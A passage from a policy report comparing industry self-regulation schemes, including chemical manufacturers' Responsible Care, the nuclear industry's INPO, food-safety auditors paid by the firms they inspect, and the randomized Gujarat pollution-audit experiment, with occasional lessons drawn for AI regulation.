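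Companies that ask for regulation, as some AI developers also do, invite the suspicion that they want to burden their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily and could end up with a protected market. In this case the suspicion is only partly justified. The leading firms want a law requiring a precaution they already pay for, and they could gain from it much as DuPont gained from a ban on chemicals it had promised to give up. But the public would also benefit if the remaining suppliers took the same precaution. Small companies can get free screening software from two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, though they would still have to pay people to investigate flagged orders.

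Support for a law in principle has not always extended to specific bills. In 2021 Maryland legislators proposed to certify gene synthesis companies and to fine those operating without a certificate up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed the bill, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. The bill died without a floor vote, and Congress has not yet passed one of its own.

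## Industry bodies in chemicals and nuclear power

The gene synthesis consortium tests a company when it joins and then trusts it to keep up the standard. American chemical manufacturers relied on trust even more than the consortium does. Under Responsible Care, their programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, members assessed themselves. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, set up a body that sent inspectors into every plant after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

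### A code that members marked themselves

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish one company from another. Canadian producers had launched the Responsible Care programme in the mid-1980s. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it and required every member to take part.

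The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and the handling of products after sale. They specified which procedures companies should have, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

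Each year a member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcing the codes as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Its policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. It did offer help to members that seemed to be falling behind.

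In *Policing Pollution*, an early study of the programme, mainly in Australia, Gunningham (1994) saw some reason for hope. He thought the large multinationals that led it had a real interest in making it work, because the public readily connects a chemical accident with the company that owns the plant. But smaller firms depended less on a famous name, and every firm felt pressure for short-term profit. He recommended co-regulation, in which outsiders help oversee the industry.

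### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the emissions the plants reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To compare plants of different sizes, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry in each year, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They counted a firm as improving if the average score of its plants fell.

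Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry sped up, while members kept improving at roughly their old pace. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that controlled for lasting differences between firms. That method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

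This kind of comparison can make the programme look less effective than it is if the firms that joined had the hardest pollution problems. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant then joins too, though nothing about that plant prompted the decision. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes relative to that of similar plants, the programme is a more plausible cause. The method assumes that Dow does not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

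The version the two economists published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of reductions.

Their earlier draft gives a smaller figure, 7–9%, for toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, but only in some of its calculations. The draft's main estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and the measure, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

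Joining Responsible Care could lead a firm to pollute more by reducing the pressure on it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more damage to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had introduced Responsible Care. The programme seems to have protected the industry's shared reputation even though members' emissions did not fall faster. King and Lenox explain how this could happen. Unlike overfishing, which depletes fish stocks whatever people think of it, pollution damages a chemical company's reputation only if people notice, so its trade association can try to improve public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

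The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), a working paper, lists their study among those that found members improving. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

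*Irresponsible Care*, a report by the American consumer and environmental campaign group PIRG, counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' sites from 1990 to 2003 and found no decline. But a count of members' accidents alone cannot show whether they would have had more without the programme.

### The industry's reply and outside certification

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, defends Responsible Care with its members' own results. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 members had cut the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% and of their nitrogen oxide emissions by 15%. These reductions are substantial, but the figures have the opposite weakness to PIRG's count. Emissions also fell at non-members in the 1990s, so a decline among members does not by itself show that the programme caused it.

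According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, the association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002 because progress had levelled off in some areas, few outsiders gave the programme any credit, and there were calls for independent oversight. The law had also caught up. In 1988, 87% of the programme's requirements went beyond the law, but by 2002 only 25% did. After a heated debate among members, the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005.

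This change let researchers test whether outside checks made self-regulation more effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after the certification requirement. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

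Accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Still, the results give reason not to expect much from an audit alone. Auditors can only check a company against the standard it has adopted. If that standard requires procedures but lets the company set its own targets, a plant can pass the audit and pollute as much as before.

### Grades behind closed doors

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island wanted stricter federal rules, but it also told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This report's fullest description of INPO's methods comes from *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), which examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

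In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Each utility contributed according to how many reactors it owned. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its board consisted mainly of utility chief executives.

INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, using a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were working staff from other companies' plants, who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, when possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. Writing and reviewing the report took about two more weeks. INPO avoided checklists because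 it did not want plants to aim only to tick boxes.

INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and read out the grade of every site. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner that evening, with the other guests present, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

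Chemical executives also pressed laggards at industry meetings, but they had little information beyond what each company said about itself. A nuclear executive had to answer for the findings of a team that had spent two weeks in the plant. Other utilities could then lend staff to help fix the problems.

Utilities had a financial reason, as well as the fear of embarrassment, to seek good grades from INPO. They insure their plants against damage and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly. The insurer's staff could see INPO's grades, and it charged well-rated plants less. It also required each utility to belong to INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and the oil-spill commission thought that any that tried would soon face losing its insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a specialised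 insurer for frontier AI, preferably also owned by the firms it insures.

This insurance covers the utility's own losses, while a federal law limits what the utility can owe its neighbours after an accident. That leaves a narrower gap between the company's interests and the public's than it would in many other industries, because a meltdown that endangers the neighbours also destroys a very expensive reactor.

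### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention concerned Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and later met him privately. The plant kept running throughout, and in late 1986 its grade improved to 4.

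The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They had complained to managers without success before going to the regulator. In interviews the company conducted afterwards, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

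The oil-spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's chronology suggests that the engineers did. INPO had known for more than two years that something was badly wrong and had repeatedly told the company, but its warnings did not close the plant. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. If that was already the rule in the 1980s, nobody applied it to Peach Bottom, which ran for more than a year after its first 5.

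INPO had more effect on what happened next. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and drew up a recovery plan that left most of its senior managers in place. But a panel of industry experts that INPO had convened told the company that the problem was at headquarters. In September 1987 INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. Pate then called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" in a letter to the company, and asked it to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

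Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, and the chairman retired in April, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local group critical of nuclear power. In August the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, which it described as the largest ever for a utility (NRC, 1988). The first reactor restarted in April 1989, and a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

That cost mattered far more than the fine. In the earlier example of six firms, a company gained a net $8 million by skipping a precaution. Such neglect would no longer be profitable if it raised the chance of a $300 million shutdown by more than 2.7 percentage points. INPO could make neglect more likely to be discovered, but only the NRC could order the shutdown.

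### Secrecy

The public does not see INPO's grades. Inspection reports go to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and when INPO shares a lesson with other plants, it removes the name of the site. But INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and alerts the agency to serious problems at particular plants.

Supporters of confidentiality usually argue that staff will speak more frankly to inspectors if their words cannot appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But confidentiality also prevents people who live near a reactor from finding out how the industry's own inspectors judge it. In September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, ordered Philadelphia Electric and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to hand over files on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, after failing for months to persuade the company to release them. Philadelphia Electric appealed, and the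 state gained access to confidential material only through an agreement in February 1989.

Peach Bottom itself weakens the case for secrecy. Three years of private letters and meetings did not change the company's leadership, but its president resigned within weeks of Pate's letter, after the criticism had become public. Other pressures had built up by then, including the costs of the shutdown and the NRC's rejection of the company's explanations.

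The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for its work.

### What the nuclear safety record can prove

American reactors have become more reliable since the 1980s. The oil-spill commission reported fewer automatic emergency shutdowns per year and a sixfold fall in what it called collective radiation accident rates. It believed INPO had helped.

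It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent emergency shutdowns, since a reactor earns no revenue while it is idle. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care using about 1,400 firms that had not joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem arises when nearly every firm in an industry adopts a programme at once.

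The absence of another meltdown is also only weak evidence that INPO works, because it would not be surprising even if INPO had done nothing. About 100 reactors running for 30 years amount to 3,000 reactor-years. Suppose a meltdown would happen once in 3,000 reactor-years without INPO, and INPO halved the risk. The chance of 30 years without a meltdown would be about 37% without INPO and 61% with it.

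A near miss in 2002 showed the limits of the whole system. Workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held in the pressurised cooling water. The corrosion had been spreading for years while both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. The NRC had wanted the plant to check that part of the reactor for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until February 2002. A second inspector adds less protection than it seems to if both inspectors miss the same problem or are reluctant to interrupt production.

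### Why INPO had more force

INPO's record is imperfect, but it could find out much more about its members than the chemical association could about its own, and INPO's members had more to lose.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 chemical firms with very different products | 26 utilities running 104 reactors |
| Companies outside the scheme | Most US chemical firms | None |
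| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | A team of about 20, mostly from outside the utility, every two years |
| Who saw the results | The trade association | All the chief executives and the insurer, plus the NRC if problems were serious |
| What a bad performer risked | Expulsion, which had never happened | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, loss of insurance and closure by the NRC |

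The nuclear utilities had only 26 chief executives, so everyone could know who ran the worst plant. Their reactors used a small number of designs, so an engineer from one plant could judge another and bring home useful ideas. But the utilities had the same kinds of reactors before Three Mile Island, and they mostly kept to themselves. The accident convinced them that the worst operator could end the business for everyone, since they all needed the government's permission to run a reactor.

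Like nuclear utilities, chemical firms shared a reputation, but most of them did not join Responsible Care. Its members also competed with each other and had trade secrets to protect. Government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a company that helped another fix its plant was seldom helping a rival. The oil-spill commission expected secrecy about technology to be an obstacle to creating a body like INPO for offshore drilling.

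The commission also insisted that any such body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, because it lobbied against stricter safety rules. Responsible Care had the same problem. The association that ran it had begun in 1872 to protect sulphuric acid makers from harmful regulation, and defending the industry was still one of its main tasks.

The largest difference between the two programmes was the regulator's role. Joseph Rees, who studied both, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as King and Lenox recount. INPO could threaten a stubborn utility with the NRC's attention, and it had twice chosen to show the agency its assessment of a plant. The EPA regulated chemical plants but did not enforce the Responsible Care codes, and companies sent their self-assessments to their trade association.

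Electric utilities behaved differently when no regulator backed their promises. The industry that runs reactors also burns coal, which leaves toxic ash. Utilities opposed regulation of the ash and offered a voluntary plan to manage it, and the EPA held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed, releasing more than a billion gallons of coal ash onto the surrounding land and into nearby rivers.

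## Auditors paid by the companies they inspect

Outside certification of Responsible Care had no clear effect on members' emissions or accidents, and the auditors' dependence on the companies they inspect may be part of the reason. In most industries, the company being inspected chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

Suppose an audit firm expects $5,000 in future profit from a client and would lose that client if it wrote a harsh report. Passing a dangerous factory could cost the audit firm $1 million, but only if a disaster follows and somebody blames the audit. If that happens with one dangerous factory in a thousand, leniency has an expected cost of $1,000, and the audit firm comes out $4,000 ahead. This incentive can lead to lenient audits even if nobody offers a bribe or intends to cheat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting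 Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

### Top marks for a contaminated peanut plant

The Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut paste and peanut butter for other companies' crackers, ice cream and pet food. In March 2008 an inspector from AIB, an audit firm the company had hired, visited its plant in Blakely, Georgia. He gave it 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. A second audit firm gave the plant 91 out of 100 the next month.

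A 2009 *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by CorpWatch, reported that the plant knew in advance when the AIB inspector was coming. He had less than a day to check a site that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month, and he did not have to test for salmonella. The newspaper also reported that he specialized in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were prone to salmonella. AIB's head disputed this, telling *Food Engineering* that the inspector had extensive experience in the peanut industry.

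The company's own tests had found salmonella seven times early in 2008, and it had shipped the product after retests came back negative. Perishable Pundit, a food-industry website, reported that Kellogg, a customer that relied on AIB's audits, said it would have expected the auditor to review the plant's test results. Even then, he might still have missed the contamination, because managers fabricated laboratory certificates for food that was untested or had tested positive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*.

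The Week's *Former peanut company head sentenced to 28 years for salmonella outbreak* reports that the resulting outbreak sickened 714 people in 46 states. The CDC estimated that the true number was above 22,000, including nine deaths. In September 2015 a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the company's former president, to 28 years in prison. His brother, a food broker, got 20 years, and a former quality manager got five. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015) notes that prosecutors had charged them with defrauding customers, not with killing or sickening anybody.

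### Cantaloupes washed without disinfectant

Large retailers required Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, to get an audit. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), a retailer gave the farm's distributor a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and the farm picked Primus Labs, which sent a subcontractor.

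In August 2010 the subcontractor's president, who had done consulting work for the farm, gave its packing facility 95%. The farm's owners, Eric and Ryan Jensen, said he then suggested replacing the machine that cooled the melons in recirculated, chlorinated water. They bought second-hand potato equipment and stopped disinfecting the wash water. On 25 July 2011 another auditor spent about four hours at the facility and gave it 96%, again a "superior" rating.

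This auditor wrote on the front page of his report that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution, but he deducted no points for it. The FDA had issued only guidance on cantaloupes. The subcontractor's president told congressional staff that "guidelines are opinions," and under Primus's policy, auditors deducted points for breaking the FDA's regulations but not for ignoring its guidance.

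In September the FDA took 39 samples at the facility and found *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, in 13 of them. It considered the untreated water and the potato equipment probable causes. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) lists a final toll of 147 illnesses, 33 deaths and one miscarriage. The Jensens pleaded guilty to misdemeanours for selling contaminated food. In January 2014 a judge sentenced each of them to five years' probation, including six months of home detention, and $150,000 in restitution.

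An inspector with no ties to the farm would have had to score the wash water the same way, so a conflict of interest cannot fully explain the second audit. But competition for clients may have influenced the scoring rules. Primus's president said his firm would "be a rogue element" if it held clients to a higher standard than the industry's. A firm that did so could easily have lost business to the other auditors on the retailer's list.

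Primus gave a passing grade in about 98% of its audits between 2008 and 2010. That proves little, since most of the farms may have deserved to pass. Two notorious failures also do not show how often auditors mislead their readers, which can only be found by repeating the auditors' measurements.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and the economists Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Farmers there had sued in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court responded by ordering audits of highly polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Auditors visited each plant three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. They sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

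The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the formal safeguards were strict. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

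The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits by private firms. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
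- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

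Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under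 the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board's penalties explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but under 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore exposed only the worst polluters to a high risk of punishment. If the board had never punished anyone, the new system might have produced accurate reports without making the water any cleaner.

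Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and its timing offers some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system just as the bonus began, with no similar rise at the others. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else may have changed at the same time. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

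The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. The board's leaders had approved on-site rechecks in 2012, but as of 2019 officials were still only reading the auditors' reports, according to 3ie. The experiment did not test random assignment and fixed fees without rechecks, so auditors may be less honest under this arrangement than they were in the study.

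### Growers' rules and government inspectors

In 2006, an *E. coli* outbreak from bagged Californian spinach sickened more than 200 people. The next year, companies that ship and sell the state's leafy greens formed the California Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement. The industry wrote the safety standards with advice from scientists and officials, according to The Packer's *The Golden State Sets the Gold Standard for Food Safety*. The companies also fund the programme, but state inspectors carry out the audits, some of them unannounced.

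Joining is voluntary, but members must comply with the rules and correct every fault that inspectors find. The state had originally planned to follow the agreement with a compulsory order for all growers (Insurance Journal, 2007), so those who stayed out could expect to be regulated later anyway. Within three years, members were handling 99% of California's leafy greens. This form of co-regulation solves the auditor's conflict of interest because companies cannot replace an inspector they dislike.

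Inspectors conducted 470 audits in the 2015–16 season and found 99.5% compliance, according to Food Safety News' *CA leafy greens audits find more compliance than citations* (2016). That rate is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts every checkpoint equally. Each audit had 185 checkpoints, so the 385 citations were less than half a percent of about 87,000 checks. A farm could irrigate with contaminated water and still comply on 184 of 185 points. About a quarter of the citations concerned water use.

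Outbreaks have continued. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from the region around Yuma, Arizona, which has a nearly identical agreement, sickened 210 people and killed five. Investigators found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal. Romaine from California caused another outbreak late that year, and in 2019 lettuce from the Salinas Valley sickened 167 people.

The Californian programme then tightened its water rules. German reports in *Audit Data Shows Strong Compliance with New LGMA Water Requirements* that each audit came to include 92 checkpoints on water alone. In 2021 the programme also endorsed guidance on testing crops before harvest. These changes suggest that the earlier standards had gaps, which honest enforcement could not have closed. As with INPO, nearly every company joined, so nobody can say how much harm the programme has prevented. Some contamination is likely in any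 crop grown outdoors and eaten raw.

### Choices in designing an audit

| | Peanut Corporation | Jensen Farms | Gujarat experiment | Leafy greens agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The company | The farm, from a retailer's list | Researchers, at random | The state |
| Who pays | The company | The farm | A central fund | Member companies, through the programme |
| What the auditor examines | The plant, on an announced visit without salmonella tests | Compliance with regulations, but not guidance | Pollution readings and control equipment | Compliance with the industry's standards |
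| Who receives the report | The company and its customers | The farm and its buyers | The plant and the regulator | The programme's compliance staff |
| Who checks the auditor | No federal agency | No federal agency | Engineering colleges | The US Department of Agriculture |

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Factories in Gujarat now pay for their own audits, but they cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random, though Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

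A customer can also send its own inspectors. Nestlé, which would itself have suffered from bad peanuts, audited Peanut Corporation's facilities in 2002 and 2006 and rejected it as a supplier, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009).

Even an independent auditor can miss the main danger without the right to arrive unannounced, take samples and read internal test results. This is also a concern for the audits that AI companies have promised. The standards that auditors apply matter too. Carvajal (2012) reports in *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* that, after the cantaloupe outbreak, members of Congress asked the FDA to address audits that ignored the agency's guidance and the industry's best practices.

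The audit report then has to reach someone who will act on it. The Jensens' distributor could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower to fix faults after a passing grade. By contrast, Gujarat's auditors reported to a board that could cut off a factory's electricity, and the nuclear industry's inspectors shared their grades with the plants' insurer.

Repeat measurements can make leniency unprofitable. In the example at the start of this section, the lenient auditor came out $4,000 ahead. If rechecks exposed one false report in five, the threat of losing its licence would deter the auditor as long as the licence was worth more than $20,000, the future profit from four such clients. The people doing the rechecks also need watching. Duflo and her colleagues, whose experiment ran for only two years, warned that the rechecking staff might eventually begin to collude with the auditors.

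## When self-regulation has worked

Honest audits cut pollution at Gujarat's dirtiest factories because the state regulator could close them. In most of the older industries too, one safeguard did little without another. Writing for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King, who studied the chemical industry with Michael Lenox, says effective programmes have direct sanctions first, then clear and impartial checks, and then a forum where members can revise the rules.

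The cases in the earlier sections suggest a longer list of seven conditions. The ratings below are rough judgements, and "untested" means that no serious harm arose for the scheme to catch.

| Scheme | Believable threat of regulation | Few, similar firms | Shared reputation | Conduct outsiders can measure | Sanctions that bite | Independent checks | Harm that shows early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
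| University recombinant DNA research, from 1976 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Untested | Few known breaches |
| Companies' own safety findings on food ingredients | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Sometimes | Unknown number of findings never reported |
| FDA consultation on engineered crops | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Untested | Nearly all developers took part |
| Refuges for Bt corn, before 2011 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Compliance fell |
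| Gene synthesis consortium | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Leading firms screen, many others may not |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Members cut pollution no faster than other firms |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Plants became more reliable |
| California leafy greens agreement | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nearly all handlers joined, but outbreaks continued |

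### Threats, numbers and reputations

A believable threat of regulation gave INPO's private warnings much of their force, and California's plan for a compulsory order gave lettuce handlers a reason to join their agreement. The recombinant DNA companies are harder to explain by the threat of regulation, because they kept registering safety committees with NIH after the main bills in Congress had died.

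*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested which kinds of government pressure make companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. It used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and looked at whether facilities that had made this commitment then complied better with the law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

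The two results are consistent if facilities that sign up under threat mainly want the protection that signing gives them, whereas regular inspections make it riskier to neglect the work afterwards. But facilities were not randomly assigned to volunteer or to be threatened, so the volunteers may have been better run to begin with. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked least well at the facilities that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

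Being few and similar helped the nuclear utilities police one another. In gene synthesis, by contrast, a few large companies agreed on a strict protocol while hundreds of others stayed outside it. Lenox thinks Responsible Care survived a similar gap because its free-riders were mostly small firms, or firms that made few chemicals, and the public hardly noticed their absence. Large companies such as Dow and DuPont had enough at stake to keep the programme going without them. The number of firms that stay out therefore matters less than the damage one of them could do, and a single DNA supplier could do a great deal.

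A shared reputation gives firms a reason to act together, but that reputation depends on what people perceive. Nash contrasts chemicals with pharmaceuticals. A 1998 study estimated that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the US, but patients also feel the benefits of medicine, and drug makers saw no need for an industry code like Responsible Care. Chemical companies sold mostly to other manufacturers, so the public saw the risks of their products and few of the benefits.

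Some firms join a code to stand apart from their industry. About a third of the members of the American textile makers' association adopted its environmental code. Those that did tended to supply companies such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own. A scheme like this can work even when firms don't share a reputation, but it reaches only firms whose customers care about its standards.

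### Measuring, checking and punishing

Visibility helped with engineered crops because developers could hardly hide them from the FDA. It achieved little among corn growers, because for years the seed companies did not use their own purchase records to find those who broke the rules. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, outsiders could look up members' toxic emissions but had no target to judge them against.

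Lenox suggests that governments publish such data so that outsiders can identify the worst firms. This would weaken another of the seven conditions, a shared reputation, since the public could tell firms apart. That may not be a loss, because a careful firm could then earn trust without waiting for its competitors to agree on a code.

The best comparison of sanctions across industries is a 2003 study by Lenox and Nash, which examined four trade association programmes using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Lenox presents expulsion only as a likely explanation, which is fair because the four programmes differ in many other ways.

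The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, expelled companies that broke its rules. According to Nash, it suspended several companies that missed a 1992 deadline for assessing themselves, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it began sending members' environmental policies to an outside verifier and expelled three companies that refused to take part. It expelled nine more for refusing the site audits it introduced in 1998. These penalties were all for refusing to be checked, which is much easier to prove than careless handling of chemicals. The association kept the names of the expelled firms secret.

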